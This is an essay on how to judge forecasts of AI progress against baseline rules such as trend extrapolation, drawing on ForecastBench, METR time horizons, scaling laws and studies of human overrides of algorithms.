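On the four percentage benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the median forecast easily beat the no-change rule but did about as well as a rule that closes half of every gap. A comparison with a family of rules can end in four ways.

| Result | What an analyst may conclude | What an analyst may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The group beats every rule | The forecasts contained something that the rules lacked. If one rule shared the group's leaning, this was probably insight. | The group will win again on other subjects or at another pace of progress. |
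| The group beats some rules, and the best one is too close to call | The group did better than the assumptions behind the losing rules, such as "nothing changes". | The group equals the best rule. With few questions, even a large difference can look like this. |
| The group ties with the best rule, and an equivalence test confirms it | Anyone with the rule could have been as accurate, so the group's win over its rivals is not evidence of insight. | The group had no insight, or its members didn't think. |
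| The group loses to the best rule | On these questions, the rule was the better forecast to use. | The group knew nothing that the rule left out. |

If a rule that always predicts fast progress does as well as the winning group, a general leaning toward fast progress is enough to explain the group's accuracy. If the rule instead extrapolates a trend, forecasters could have matched the group using only the published scores.

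### Knowing which trend will last

A trend rule needs no judgment to run, but someone had to believe that the trend would continue, which can be controversial. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* describes a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that METR's time horizons were on an S-curve and about to level off. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. Anyone who had expected the trend to continue was right about something that specialists disputed. If a rule has an expert's judgment built into it, a tie between them may show only that the rule reproduces that judgment well.

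The point about who deserves the credit is fair, and it also applies to market prices, because a price contains the traders' knowledge and anyone can copy it. According to *The copier line*, ForecastBench runs its own AI models on the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the models score about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score 71. The copier's good score doesn't show that the traders know nothing, but someone who can already see the price gains nothing from a forecaster who repeats it.

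The same goes for a trend once it is public. A forecaster who chose METR's four-month doubling time over the seven-month one in spring 2025 made a good choice, but anyone could have made the same forecast from the published trend. An expert adds nothing further on those questions, but may be needed again when the trend changes.

An analyst can test whether forecasters are skilled at choosing trends, but one series isn't enough, because a coin toss between two candidate rates picks the better one half the time. Suppose forecasters choose between the older and the newer pace for ten separate series. Someone guessing would get eight or more right 5.5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. The ten need to include series that slowed down or kept a steady pace, as WeirdML did, because otherwise someone who always picks the faster rate will look skilled.

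### Habits with good reasons behind them

Some people expect fast progress on every question because they have thought about what drives it. One such reason is the scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power to train it. In a simple form,

error = a × C^(−b)

C is the computing power, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by 21%. Someone who knows this and sees companies buying more and more chips has reason to expect almost every benchmark score to rise. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends, investment and scaling laws among the inputs that have real predictive value.

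It is less clear how far these grounds reach. A commenter on *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay sceptical of METR's measure, defended the time-horizon trend as an empirical regularity like the scaling laws. The essay's author replied that the scaling laws have more evidence behind them, but that their implications for timelines are also unclear. The scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text. Predicting its score on a hacking benchmark takes further assumptions, so the laws give better reason to expect improvement than to expect any particular speed.

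Scores can't show a forecaster's reasons, even excellent ones. Suppose one forecaster answers 80% to every question because of the scaling laws, and another does so because AI is exciting. Their scores will be identical whatever happens. A year of fast AI progress is evidence that high forecasts suited that year, but it doesn't help tell which reason was behind a forecast.

To tell the two apart, an analyst needs questions on which the reason and the habit lead to different answers. For example, one could ask for a benchmark forecast that assumes spending on training stops growing next year. The first forecaster should lower the estimate, while the second has no particular reason to. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions like this to make forecasts more useful to decision-makers. The climate questions in the 2022 tournament are a cruder check, because AI scaling laws give no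 reason to expect cheap hydrogen.

This matters when people start to trust the winners on other subjects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers look forward to finding the panelists who were most accurate on questions such as coding benchmarks and seeing what they believe about other topics. After a period of fast AI progress, the most accurate panelists will tend to be the most bullish, and their other forecasts will probably be bullish too, whether or not they have insight. The exercise would be more informative if the organisers first adjusted for how bullish each panelist is in general.

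### Forecasters who extrapolate on purpose

Many forecasters use a trend rule themselves, so tying with one would not embarrass them. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that she must have forecast AI companies' revenue for 2025 by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a suitable number. For 2026, her median forecast for any benchmark in the Epoch Capabilities Index that is far from its ceiling is the value the index implies. Epoch AI found that many survey respondents, in explaining their revenue forecasts, seemed to assume two- to threefold annual growth. One superforecaster on ForecastBench explained a forecast with "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

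In such cases, the group and the rule tie because they use the same method, though the group may have thought carefully before choosing it. The null model implies only that the rule is enough to explain the group's accuracy.

A careful forecaster who looks for anything that might break the trend will usually find nothing and submit the same trend forecast as a careless one who never looked. Their forecasts differ only on the exceptions, and a short test may not contain any. If one question in 20 is an exception, a set of 20 has a 36% chance of including none, and a set of 50 has an 8% chance.

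Recognizing exceptions to the rule can improve a forecaster's score a lot. Suppose the rule says 90% every time and is well calibrated on ordinary questions, but on one question in 20 something makes the event almost impossible. The rule's average Brier score is about 0.126. Someone who copies the rule on the other 19 and says 5% on the exception scores about 0.086, which is a skill score of 0.32 relative to the rule.

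Informal extrapolation is also less reliable than it sounds. On the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench, Epoch AI found that respondents with mid-range forecasts relied on past rates of improvement but arrived at different numbers, often without making clear which data they used. On Cybench, it cited failure to extrapolate existing trends as one likely reason that forecasts were too low. A better survey would show respondents the trend forecast first and ask them to explain any departure from it. The analyst could then score the departures separately.

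### Broken legs

Trend rules need a data series, and experts may be most useful where there isn't one. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include ten tasks with no past scores to extend. She predicted that AI would manage five of them by the end of the year, such as organising a birthday party for about 20 children, and would not manage the other five, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80% confident in each prediction.

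We can still compare these forecasts with a baseline. If Cotra is right about four tasks in each group, as she expects, her Brier score will be 0.16, while a rule that assigns 80% to all ten tasks will score 0.34. Some of that lead would come from common sense, because a wedding is obviously harder than a birthday party. One of her five negative forecasts has already failed. She expected that AI still would not be able to write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal from scratch, but in September it settled the Navier-Stokes problem.

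*The “Length” of “Horizons”* doubts that progress on benchmarks reveals much about when AI will gain very different abilities, because benchmarks consist of tasks whose solutions people can specify and check in advance. It compares such forecasts to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. If that is right, success at forecasting benchmarks alone is a poor reason to trust either a rule or an expert on new kinds of event.

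Paul Meehl described the classic case for overriding a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to account for them, but we know he has broken his leg and can be nearly certain that it will keep him from going.

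Facts this clear are unusual in AI forecasting. Mayland's discovery that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years before awarding a prize comes close. Some survey respondents thought companies would hide high scores on Cybench, which looked like a broken leg but wasn't a good reason to depart from the rule.

Overriding a rule's forecast r with a different forecast g improves the expected Brier score only if the true probability is closer to g than to r. Raising 30% to 90%, for example, helps only if the true probability is above 60%, so a change in the right direction can still make the score worse. A forecaster who often makes this change should be able to show that the events happened more than 60% of the time.

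#### How often overrides help

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, using more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software made each initial forecast, and staff could then adjust it. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Perhaps people make large changes only when they know something specific, but make small ones when they just feel like doing something. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests a bias towards optimism.

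Bail judges did worse than the algorithm advising them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who see an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial and may override it. Some judges release more people than others, a disposition much like bullishness. The study removes the effect of this disposition by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who overrides the algorithm only out of general leniency or strictness would tie with it.

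About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who beat the algorithm used the information in it much as their colleagues did, so their advantage seems to come from information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

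The weaker judges were also more likely to overreact to vivid but uninformative events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants. Forecasters could make a similar mistake by raising all their forecasts after one impressive AI release.

Neither study is about technology forecasts, so the direction of the bias may not carry over. Company staff were too optimistic about sales, whereas in spring 2026 the expert panel's median time-horizon forecasts were below even METR's slowest published trend. The studies are more useful for showing that overrides vary a lot in quality and that a minority of people may be good at them. Finding that minority in AI forecasting will be hard, because a typical tournament has only dozens of questions, while courts have thousands of cases.

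### What to do with each result

If the group beats every rule, its forecasts are worth using on similar questions. The rules are still worth running, because they take almost no effort and will show whether the group loses its advantage when progress speeds up or slows down. On a new subject, the group has to beat the rules again before its forecasts deserve the same trust.

When the best rule and the group score too closely to tell which is better, forecasters can average the group's forecast with that of a rule chosen in advance. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager* compared models, managers and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination did best in all five, explaining 16% more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two alone.

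The formula for averaging a crowd's forecasts gives an equal mixture of the group and the rule a Brier score equal to the average of their two scores minus D/4, where D is the average squared difference between their forecasts. The mixture therefore beats both whenever their scores differ by less than D/2. If the group and the rule typically disagree by 20 percentage points, D is 0.04 and D/2 is 0.02. If the group then scores 0.19 and the rule scores 0.20, the mixture scores 0.185. For quantities that grow multiplicatively, averaging the logarithms makes more sense. Combining the experts' 3.4 hours for METR's 80% time horizon with the middle trend's 5.8 hours this way gives 4.4 hours.

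After a confirmed tie, the rule is the better choice for routine questions with a good data series, unless an encompassing test shows that the group adds information, in which case a mixture of the two is better. The rule takes less effort, and anyone can see how it works. People's time is better spent on questions without a series and on looking for "broken legs", unusual facts that the rule doesn't account for. They should record the reason for each override and its size, so that somebody can later check whether it helped. On ForecastBench, forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, so uncertain questions may be a good place to start.

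They should also decide in advance what would make them abandon the rule. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends, with concrete triggers for rethinking, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. A statistical trigger could be two results in a row above the rule's 80% range. If the range is right and the results are independent, the chance of that is 1%.

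If the group loses to the rule, the analyst should use the rule, provided that nobody picked it with hindsight. Before dropping the group altogether, the analyst should check whether its errors come from a consistent bias. A group that is always 15 points too low but ranks the questions well may beat the rule after a correction. That correction should be estimated on old questions and tested on new ones. If the group still loses, only the members whose recorded overrides have improved on the rule are worth keeping.
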